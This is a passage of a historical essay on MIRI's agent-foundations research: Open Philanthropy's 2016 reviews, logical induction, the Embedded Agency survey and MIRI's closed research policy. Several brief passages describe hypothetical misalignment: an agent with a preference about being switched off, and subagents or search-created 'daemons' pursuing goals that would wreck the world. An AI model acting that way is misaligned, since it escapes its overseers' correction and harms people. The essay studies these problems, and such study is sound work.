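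Meanwhile, MIRI's public statements fell behind what its staff knew. On 21 April, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) announced *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on forecasting with long delays. It said that the methods for one problem did not seem to help with the other, and that the two solutions looked hard to reconcile. It ended by asking whether a single algorithm could solve both problems, although Garrabrant and Taylor had already found one in February.

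### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI, and found its work unusually hard to evaluate. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous eighteen months, preferably by newer staff. Eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, read the papers, as did four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah. Christiano and Steinhardt had argued about the value of MIRI's work in 2013. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

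The fifth result was logical induction. It had not been written up, and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews. The most favourable is of a paper by Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar about software that approves its own updates. They built a system for reasoning about a program that checks proofs about its successor, which checks proofs about the next, and so on for any chosen number of steps. Longer chains require stronger assumptions that very large sets exist. The outside reviewer called the work an important milestone and estimated that only about twenty people in the world could have started such a project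 immediately, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the system on an actual self-updating program.

The advisers who read that paper doubted that real AI systems would face the Löbian obstacle. One suggested easier ways around it, such as giving an agent enough extra axioms for any finite number of successors, or letting it improve one component at a time. Soares replied that adding axioms treats a symptom without explaining it, and that MIRI had tried improving one component at a time and quickly found that it did not help. However, in a change of emphasis from the 2014 agenda, he agreed that principled reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid the obstacle, and he cited logical induction as recent progress.

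### Judgements on the two halves

Neither outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was very impressed. One asked why its conditions were the right ones. The reviewer also suspected that no program could calculate how far the current probability is from its final value, which a person who has to act soon needs to know. Another drawback was the algorithm's doubly exponential running time. Soares answered that the best existing theories of ideal prediction could not be computed at all, so for his purposes the algorithm was progress, mainly because it could be computed.

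The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. Soares conceded that the paper lacked such examples and offered one. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms. A method that treats each axiom as a separate uncertain claim can end up giving probability zero to all of them being true together, and then cannot reason on the assumption that arithmetic holds.

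Reviewers were harsher about the paper on delayed results. Its algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters on a selected series of predictions, and one reviewer found gaps in the proof that this works. The length of the series is random, so learning how the fifth prediction turned out also reveals that there were at least five. That might carry information about outcomes the proof treats as still unknown. The reviewer could not confirm that the theorem was valid, but expected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote clarifications, which the authors added to the paper, showing that the disputed conditions held.

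The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives each forecaster a weight and lowers it exponentially as the forecaster's errors accumulate. Soares replied that this method fails on the paper's own example of repeated coin flips, because whenever the latest flip came up heads, it would follow the gambler who always says "heads". The criticism arose partly because the reviewer read the paper as an ordinary contribution to machine learning, which is how its authors had presented it.

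Open Philanthropy had asked reviewers how long someone else would need to get similar results. One thought an expert could reproduce the main ideas in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The other said any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Soares agreed with nearly all of the second review, including the point that the algorithm was easy to come up with.

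He also agreed that neither half was compelling alone. He found it interesting that the simplest way of respecting logical relations and the simplest way of learning frequencies did not work together, and that trying to combine them had led to a much more general theory. One adviser had partly seen this. After criticising *Inductive Coherence* at length, the adviser wrote that the difficulty of reconciling MIRI's two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting, and might lead to something more exciting. This point came from MIRI's own April post.

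### What Soares expected

Before the outside reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of being rated "good", 60% "meh" and 20% "bad". He gave the paper on delays only an 8% chance of "good", and expected complaints that it ignored obvious simplifications. He wrote that it would take "a fairly peculiar person" to find that paper really exciting, since MIRI valued it mostly in combination with *Inductive Coherence*. He gave a 70% chance that Christiano would regard the two together as real progress on logical uncertainty.

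In its grant announcement on 6 September, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable and mostly in line with these predictions, which Soares had made with low confidence. That is fair for the two halves, but he had given the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it got one. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. The gaps in the proof did not invalidate the theorem, but he had not expected a reviewer to be unable to confirm it.

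MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, the reviewers' reaction to the papers was weak evidence of the research's value, and Open Philanthropy had no easy way to assess that value.

### Yudkowsky's account of the method

In an email that Soares published with his replies, Yudkowsky had explained why he did not expect good work to look difficult. He thought progress in AI safety at this stage meant clarifying concepts. His example was the off switch. At first people only joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. Then someone recognizes the open problem of how to build an agent that has no preference about whether anyone switches it off. Researchers next solve the problem for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later for a practical system.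 An early proposal by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a large advance because people who knew of it would no longer overlook the problem.

He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still struggling with something it did not understand. He expected the techniques that people could eventually use to have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think that anyone could have found them.

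Logical induction fits this description fairly well, since its criterion takes a few sentences to state and earlier attempts were much messier. But the same description can also be used to defend weak work, because trivial and deep ideas can both look easy afterwards. Asking how long a result would take to reproduce, as Open Philanthropy did, cannot distinguish the two. A better test is whether an idea solves problems that people had already failed to solve, but outside reviewers could not apply that test to logical induction in the summer of 2016.

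### The verdict and the finished paper

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda. It compared the work it reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought the student would do substantially better with a supervisor. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

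The reviewers seem to have judged the two partial papers about right, since Soares shared many of their opinions. They also found faults in a proof and supplied a long list of related work on delayed feedback, some of which the authors had missed. They had much less evidence about where the papers might lead. MIRI was partly responsible, because it had the combined result before the reviews began and could have shown it to more people. That might not have changed the verdict, though, since Dewey and Christiano did see the result, and Open Philanthropy said it would remain very uncertain about it until MIRI wrote it up.

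The response was warmer after publication. Aaronson called the paper "major" in *Stuff That's Happened*, a post on his blog, where its question had often come up. Yuan (2016) introduced it to readers of a mathematics blog a week after its release, in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. At the MIRI question session, a staff member made a forecast about machine learning researchers who valued AIXI, an idealised model of a learning agent. They thought there was a 70% chance that at least 40% of those who spent a couple of hours on logical induction would find it at least a third as interesting as AIXI.

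The clearest evidence that the finished paper changed someone's mind is Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) describes an award of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. Open Philanthropy had expected to wait longer before increasing its support, but went ahead largely because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a "very positive review" of logical induction. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research because of most of its advisers' opinions. The reviewer had persuaded it that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, which is a weaker conclusion than that the work was probably valuable.

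### Variants and corrections

Researchers began exploring the criterion almost immediately. MIRI (2016) listed four follow-up posts in its October newsletter, including one on variations of the algorithm and one called "The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex". The title means that averaging the prices of two logical inductors does not always give another logical inductor.

In a later online discussion, a reader said that an introduction to the theory should mention defensive forecasting as a precursor, which the paper's review of related work had not done. The 2016 reviewers had little reason to bring it up, since the papers they read did not contain the betting criterion. If a draft had been public earlier, someone might have noticed the connection sooner.

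The same reader pointed out that the limit on traders' computing time is adjustable. One can require the market to withstand only traders that run in linear time, or all computable traders, however slow. Someone asked whether the second choice would make the theory trivial, because a trader with unlimited time could search for every proof and force all prices to their final values at once. The reader answered that it would not, because the criterion forbids unlimited winnings but allows finite ones, so the market can still take time to learn what the best traders know.

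A forum member who writes as Diffractor showed that the probabilities a logical inductor approaches, as its thinking time grows without end, do not themselves make a logical inductor. If a market posted those probabilities on the first day and never changed them, some trader could exploit it. One commenter found it troubling that a good reasoner would converge to prices that fail a test the reasoner itself passes.

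Another participant thought it odd but far from damning, and described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. The participant said that any "universal" method that satisfies the weaker criterion also satisfies the original one, and credited most of the proof to Sam Eisenstat, but was recalling the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. A universal method has to meet the criterion whatever list of theorems it receives, so it has to learn. The original criterion judges a market against one particular list, so someone who knew the list in advance could write suitable prices into the program. On this view, the 2016 paper should have made the universal form its main definition.

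## Embedded agency, 2014 to 2020: a framing drawn from earlier work

Logical induction dealt with one topic on MIRI's 2014 agenda. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) surveys what remained unsolved and contains no new theorem. Demski and Garrabrant argued that decision theory, logical uncertainty, self-trust and several other topics all belong to the single problem of how an agent can think and act well when it is part of the world it is trying to change. MIRI's researchers had worked on most of these topics for years, and the word "embedded" was already in use.

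### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain the problem with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game that he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. For him, the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

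Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no function that takes her actions as input, because her choice is itself a fact about the world, and she only ever takes one of the actions open to her. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. This lets her study and improve herself, but she could also change her own goals by mistake or end up with parts that work against her.

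The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent. It uses Solomonoff induction to weigh the programs that could be producing its observations, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable, so none of those worlds can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". They wanted to understand Emmy as well as they felt they understood Alexei, and would accept a theory that, like AIXI, could not be run.

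They split the problem into four overlapping areas. The first is decision theory, or how Emmy can choose without a function to maximise. In one of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But Bob can predict how she reasons, so if she shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, whereas always hiding the card costs 25. Under updateless decision theory she hides it, for the same reason that an agent pays in Nesov's coin-toss puzzle. But the theory requires her earlier self to have foreseen every situation, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

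Embedded world-models, the second area, covers how to represent a world too big to model exactly. Bayesian reasoning usually assumes that the true world is among the reasoner's initial hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads one third or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the reasoner will keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Even so, if it gives a hypothesis an initial probability of 1/1000, its total prediction score is guaranteed never to fall more than log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, behind that hypothesis's score. The quality of its actions has no such guarantee.

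Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor, or becoming a later self, that is smarter than you and still pursues your goals. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts its own proofs runs into the Löbian obstacle. An agent that trusts its later self for no reason can put off a task forever, always leaving it to a later self. Updateless decision theory also makes delegation harder because the earlier, less capable self has to choose a policy covering every possible observation. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies to choose from. Another danger is giving a successor a goal that only approximates what you want, much as a coach might select basketball players by height alone.

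The last area, subsystem alignment, is about keeping an agent's parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world might create a subagent to make money. The subagent could then suggest plans that seem to do nothing but make money, but that would wreck the world to make more. An agent can also create such a subagent by accident if it solves a problem by searching a large enough space of programs.

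### Taking the $5

The main example in the section on decision theory is an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The wiki entry *5-and-10* informally describes what can go wrong. The agent imagines taking the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it infers that $5 is the larger amount and takes it.

Demski and Garrabrant formalize this with two programs. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program has the source code of both programs and searches at length for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets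 $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The world then pays out $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is also true.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself.
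5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.

So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5. P looks absurd, but it is true because the agent never takes the $10. Löb's theorem, which made two FairBots cooperate, here leads the agent to take $5 less than it could have. Giving the agent more time does not help, because that only makes it more likely to find the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent acts on any proof in favour of the $5 and takes the $10 only by default. An agent that looked for short proofs first and acted on whichever comparison it found would take the $10, since the correct proof is very short. But if someone rewrote the world program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the correct proof would get longer while the misleading one would hardly change, and the agent would find the misleading one first.

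Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the usual formula for the action's expected consequences requires dividing zero by zero. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the formula gives an answer, but it may be a bad one. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will then expect turning right to be a disaster, because it treats turning right as evidence that its circuits are damaged.

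A better remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns what happens. Demski and Garrabrant object with the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer can't predict it or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. But an applicant with a policy of stealing would not be hired, so random thefts would teach the agent the wrong lesson about deliberate ones.

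The problem was well known on LessWrong years before the survey. It arose from Slepnev's proof-based version of updateless decision theory, in which a program tries to prove what each action would yield and takes the best one. Fallenstein was the first to point out that misleading proofs could defeat it. Nesov and another forum member asked for a formal version, and Slepnev supplied one on 25 March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent checks proofs from an outside program before acting, but a malicious program can give it a proof that passes the check and still leads it to the worse action.

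Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, explained which agents are vulnerable to the problem. An agent that takes any action it can prove will bring at least $7 is safe, because it only has to prove something about the action it takes. An agent that compares actions also has to consider those it won't take, and it can prove anything about those. The problem also affects an agent that keeps to a default action unless it can prove that another is better. Slepnev had found two remedies by then, one of which makes the agent take an action whenever it proves that it won't take it.

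Logical induction did not solve the problem either, as Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). A rich enough trader can use conditional bets to make the better action look bad. The agent then avoids that action, so the trader's false bets on it are called off and lose no money. The trader's bets on the action the agent takes are accurate, so the trader keeps its money and can repeat this the next day.

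### Three precursors

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already objected that standard models compute the agent separately from its environment. They compared this to dualism in the philosophy of mind, and pointed out that an agent that doesn't realise something could alter its memory may take great risks. They moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, and then had the environment run the code as well. In their final definition, the value of a history of agent states π₁, …, πₜ₋₁ is

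V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum is over the possible next states πₜ, ρ is the probability that the environment produces that state, u is how desirable the history is, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. After the first step the environment does everything, and the line between it and the agent can blur or vanish. One of their examples is a pattern of cells in the Game of Life that has to protect its "heart" from patterns drifting in from outside.

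This has much in common with Emmy's situation. Demski and Garrabrant cite Orseau and Ring's paper, but object that it defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a designer outside the world who chooses which agent to put in it, a viewpoint an embedded agent cannot take. MIRI had known Orseau and Ring's work for years. Muehlhauser discussed some of their earlier results with Orseau in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), and Fallenstein and Soares used the phrase "space-time embedded intelligence" in the title of a 2014 conference paper.

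Another precursor was a series of LessWrong posts on "naturalized induction" by Rob Bensinger, who later edited *Embedded Agency*. Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner can learn about the world while treating its own thinking as something that happens in that world. Yudkowsky had written down his thoughts on Facebook and answered questions for several hours. Bensinger then worked out how to explain the ideas, and several people, including Yudkowsky, commented on his drafts. This process was meant to describe open problems using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible.

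Bensinger's example is Cai, a program that sees a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta patches and has to predict the next one. Cai believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid and that the colours show the states of the four tiles next to it. On one hypothesis, each colour always stands for the same state, but the laws for how tiles change are complicated. On another, the laws are very simple, but a grey tile to the north looks black. Both fit everything Cai has seen so far, but they predict different futures. Cai therefore needs beliefs about how its experiences relate to the physical world, as well as beliefs about that world. In *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger then discussed the problem this causes for Solomonoff induction, which does not include such beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* later offered a formal theory of naturalized induction.

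The third precursor, MIRI's research agenda, was the broadest. MIRI released it on 23 December 2014 under its original title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent lets its programmers correct their mistakes. They wrote that a smarter-than-human agent would be "embedded within and computed by a complex universe", and asked how to formalise this.

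They gave an example of what goes wrong when a model separates a system from its surroundings. Researchers had used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts the simulation's designers thought relevant.

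Soares and Fallenstein also used the history of chess to explain what they hoped theory could do. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program that searches the tree of possible moves. Nobody could run it, but it showed what practical programs should try to approximate. Solomonoff had done something similar for prediction by specifying which worlds to consider, how likely each one is, and how to score a predictor. He assumed that the predictor is outside the world. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to specify these things for a predictor that the world itself computes.

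All six of the agenda's topics reappear in *Embedded Agency*. Decision theory kept its name. Realistic world models and logical uncertainty became embedded world-models. Reasoning about smarter agents, learning what to value, and accepting correction became parts of robust delegation. Only subsystem alignment had no section in the agenda, but it was not entirely new. Yudkowsky had written about "optimization daemons", his name for unwanted agents that a search process creates, and Garrabrant co-wrote a paper on the subject that the survey cited as a draft.

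### Working backwards to a motive

Garrabrant says he started with the topics MIRI was already working on, mostly from the Fallenstein years, and tried to state the central reason someone would care about them. He compares his method to inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. He thinks the pattern he described already existed and had led his colleagues to these topics.

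The overlap with the agenda supports Garrabrant's claim about the topics. His claim about motives is harder to check, because one can usually find some motive that fits a given list of topics. But Garrabrant had more evidence than the list, since he had worked with Fallenstein and Soares, and they had already posed the question about embedded agents in writing.

He also believes that the text did not mention AI before he edited it with Bensinger. No early draft is public to check this recollection against, but it fits the published versions fairly well, since the story of Alexei and Emmy does not depend on AI. The agenda began with superintelligence and presented its topics as things worth understanding in order to align it. Demski and Garrabrant presented nearly the same topics as a mystery about how the world works. They worried that people would build powerful systems while still using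 the wrong basic concepts, and did not imagine that those systems would fail by being "bad at counterfactuals".

### Versions and readers

Demski and Garrabrant released the survey in 2018 as a hand-drawn sequence and as a longer text. In a comment on the first drawn instalment, *Embedded Agents*, a reader asked what percentage of AI safety the subject represented. Garrabrant declined to give a figure because he led the agent foundations team and didn't want his answer taken as an official statement. He called the survey a "refactoring" of the earlier agenda, a programming term for reorganising code without changing what it does. He also compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. He said his team tried to build understanding in the hope that the problem would come to look easier, while others started from a plan and tried to fix its faults.

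To illustrate the difference, Garrabrant quoted a story by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about a puzzle Garrabrant had once given him, in which simple robots had to find their way through any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and looked for mazes that would defeat them. Garrabrant's approach was to prove everything he could about the robots until he had proved that he had a solution. Garrabrant added that the story did not quite capture how he worked.

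The paper version, a light rewrite for a more academic audience, followed in early 2019. The "robot" in the opening sentence became an "AI system", and the blog's "I" became "we". The paper's conclusion repeats Garrabrant's answer to the reader, partly word for word, including the "refactoring" and the comparison with science and engineering. The reader's question may have prompted that passage, unless Garrabrant had already drafted it.

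A similar passage concerns robust delegation. One of the authors commented under that instalment that choosing a successor might seem less basic than making decisions or having beliefs. But for an embedded agent, the author wrote, building a successor and preserving its own goals are the same problem, because its future self is another part of the environment. The paper makes the same point in much the same words.

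The section on self-reference was also added to the original survey before the large 2020 revision. It covers the liar paradox and games in which each player tries to predict the other. The discussion of logical uncertainty and the opening of the section on robust delegation were expanded at the same time.

In August 2020, Bensinger and Demski published a list of changes to all the versions, crediting the new content to Demski. Demski felt that the old text had often mentioned an idea without really explaining it. He expanded the discussions of random exploration and problems involving copies of the agent from a few sentences each to full sections. The new text also gave a better reason why an agent might know its own action, namely that a clever enough agent can work it out from its source code. Demski removed a claim that Bayesian estimates were "the end of the story" for one form of the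 basketball coach's mistake, and corrected an equation with two variables swapped. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced the revision alongside Demski's essay on good reasoning without Bayesian updating, which also discusses what happens when the true world is not among a reasoner's hypotheses.

Demski also added a section on why testing cannot easily rule out rare disasters. Suppose you want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs that eventually print a 0, the longest wait before the first 0 grows faster with program length than any computable function. A long run of 1s is therefore poor evidence that a program is safe, unless the program is very short.

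The authors apparently did not act on some readers' suggestions. One reader suggested avoiding the five-and-ten problem with a weaker logic, in which a false statement does not imply everything. Another was surprised that the paper did not cite Judea Pearl's work on causality, and the revised version still doesn't. Someone objected that an agent could in principle contain an exact model of itself, since parts of a fractal are perfect copies of the whole. In reply, someone pointed out that this works only for infinite objects, whereas real computers have finite memory.

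Apart from the 2020 revision, there is little record of who wrote which parts of the survey. Its bibliography offers some hints: the section "Stable pointers to value" shares its name with a 2017 post by Demski, and the card game comes from a 2018 post by Garrabrant, who had also written a paper with David Manheim on how optimising an approximate goal can fail. Demski and Garrabrant probably brought much of their own earlier work to the survey, but this doesn't show who drafted each section.

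Several readers said the survey was the first thing that made them feel they understood MIRI's research, and one called it the friendliest explanation available. Much of its achievement was clearer exposition. The drawings, the revisions and the original idea all contributed to that clarity.

### When did the framing begin?

Different parts of the embedded agency framing have different reasonable starting dates, and there is no clear test for whether an older text contains it. The logical induction criterion is easier to date, because Garrabrant remembers the day he thought of it and anyone can check whether an older text contains the same condition. Orseau and Ring used the word "embedded" and rejected dualism in 2012, and Bensinger was contrasting "Cartesian" with "naturalized" reasoners by early 2014. The agenda stated the question in general form in December 2014. *Formalizing Two Problems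 of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes in its abstract an agent embedded in an environment larger than itself, which covers two of Emmy's difficulties. Emmy and the four areas date from 2018.

Demski and Garrabrant could also keep improving their framing for as long as they liked, whereas a theorem is finished once it is proved. They edited the 2018 posts in place, so someone who opens them today mostly reads later text. Some of the earlier history was never written down. A forum member recalled that people at MIRI used to talk about "naturalized" agents, and that Garrabrant had said he didn't understand what naturalized agency meant. The survey may have begun as an attempt to say what was confusing about the term.

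It is hardest to say when the aim behind the work emerged. Garrabrant and Wentworth disagreed about this in comments on one of Wentworth's research plans. Garrabrant argued that a significant part of MIRI had always been trying to understand agency in general. His evidence included the programs that act on proofs. Critics took these programs as a sign that MIRI expected AI to work by formal logic. Garrabrant thought they showed the opposite, because researchers interested in one particular kind of agent would have rejected models that looked so unlike real ones. MIRI used them because they were the agents it could prove things about.

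Wentworth agreed that some vision of a general theory lay behind all this work, but denied that developing the theory had been the main goal. He asked whether each result would apply to *E. coli*, a bacterium that seeks food without thinking about itself. He doubted that the work on proof-based agents would. He thought the logical induction criterion probably would, but that it would add little to older theories. *Embedded Agency* came closest to a general theory, but even there Garrabrant had started from MIRI's topics rather than from all the agent-like systems he could think of.

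They were also arguing about how difficult the subject is. If MIRI had spent a decade directly seeking a general theory, its slow progress would be a bad sign for Wentworth, who hoped to find one. Garrabrant suggested that Wentworth treat MIRI's record as at least as discouraging as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's exact goal for half as long. He added that this wasn't much, given how few researchers were involved. He also suggested that MIRI had studied a narrower class of agents, those that reason about themselves. Wentworth replied, "This all sounds right."

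The agenda contains evidence for both Garrabrant's account and Wentworth's. Its question about embedded agents is very general, as we would expect if Garrabrant is right. But Soares and Fallenstein say they chose topics that were tractable, relevant to alignment, and unlikely to be studied in ordinary AI research. People whose main aim was a general theory of agency would have had little reason to apply the last two criteria. Wentworth's account therefore seems closer to what MIRI said at the time, though Garrabrant could answer that MIRI's papers always played up the connection to AI.

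By the end of the exchange, each had endorsed the other's research, and they differed mainly on when to study self-reference. Wentworth expected self-reference to become much easier to study once researchers understood simpler agents, and thought that one could understand a bacterium without fully understanding a person, but not the reverse. Garrabrant agreed about the bacterium but was less sure that it lacked self-reference, because its behaviour looks like the result of a search for actions that would be good if the same search produced them.

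## Closed research at MIRI from 2017 and what came of it

When Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, MIRI was keeping most of its other research to itself. It had started a new programme in 2017, and in 2018 it announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which results stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, argued that privacy would make the research faster as well as safer. By the end of 2020, he and Yudkowsky had lost too much hope in the programme to keep it as their main effort.

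### Deconfusion

The programme grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and Fallenstein had begun a predecessor around 2015. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly making small changes that reduce their errors. The alternative was meant to produce systems that people could understand and direct from the start, though Soares did not expect it to recognise pictures of cats any time soon. Researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, so MIRI now wanted engineers as well as mathematicians.

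Soares described the aim of both the new programme and the older work as deconfusion. He gave the example of a child who accepts that 8 plus infinity equals infinity and wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 equal to 0. Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By the age of 20 he was still a weaker mathematician than they were, but he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out. The right concepts can take generations to find but are fairly easy to pass on.

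Thomas Kwa, who worked under Soares in 2022 and 2023, described how Soares did this in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue on LessWrong. The researcher starts with two conflicting intuitions, typically that something is possible and that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. In one practice exercise about free will, a driver passes a cliff without swerving and feels that they could have swerved, but if the universe is deterministic, they could not have. Kwa thought this was only a confusion about the word "could". He became more confident in examining such conflicts but never learned how to find promising ones.

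It is hard to show that anyone has become less confused. Soares acknowledged that people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations to support them. Since MIRI was not going to release the technical details, outsiders would not see most of those arguments either.

### The case for privacy

Soares's most distinctive argument was about ideas that researchers never let themselves have. MIRI worried, as it had with logical induction, that its research might help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two examples to show why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. If a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI could safely publish any insight that resembled it. Probability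 theory cannot classify pictures by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can.

Soares wrote that many at MIRI, including himself, flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, because they could not tell in advance which kind of insight an idea would lead to. He feared that the ideas they avoided might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea at once and consider its dangers later, before anyone released it more widely. MIRI had already tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a lengthy procedure and general agreement. Researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there.

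These reports come from people who knew what the closed rooms were for, and Soares did not compare the work done there with the same people's work elsewhere. He had some independent support from a reader in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a LessWrong discussion of his post. The reader recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing the threats they are trying to prevent, and agreed that having to separate what you think about from what you can discuss is a real drawback.

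Soares also argued that explaining half-formed ideas takes a lot of time and helps few people. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood its motives. He thought that researchers can resolve some confusions only after they have resolved others. If so, recruiting many more people to work in parallel would help less than one might expect, and MIRI could concentrate on its own research. But if each step depends on earlier ones, an early mistake affects everything that follows, which makes early criticism more valuable.

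He conceded that the drawbacks would be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get feedback from people elsewhere, and show donors that its work was worth funding. It would also do less to speed up other people's research, and keeping secrets would take effort. He planned to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about helping outsiders less, but he expected MIRI to face most of the other drawbacks in full. The longer MIRI waited to release something, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone was to waste time rediscovering it.

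Commenters in the LessWrong discussion gave examples of these drawbacks. One was planning a dissertation on related problems and expected to be frustrated if it duplicated insights MIRI already had. Another said the people who would make the breakthroughs might still be students preparing by reading MIRI's work, and suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it was confident they were safe. A third argued that several teams are less likely than one to miss a fatal flaw.

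In the same discussion, a reader made a kind of criticism that MIRI could now expect less often. The reader observed that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function and for an agent's efforts to change its surroundings, doubted that the two had much in common, and thought MIRI was confusing itself. Soares had written that he could not explain "optimization" without taking care to avoid nonsense, and MIRI was trying to build new foundations for it. The reader had noticed the possible confusion from a post with almost no technical detail.

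### Faraday's notes

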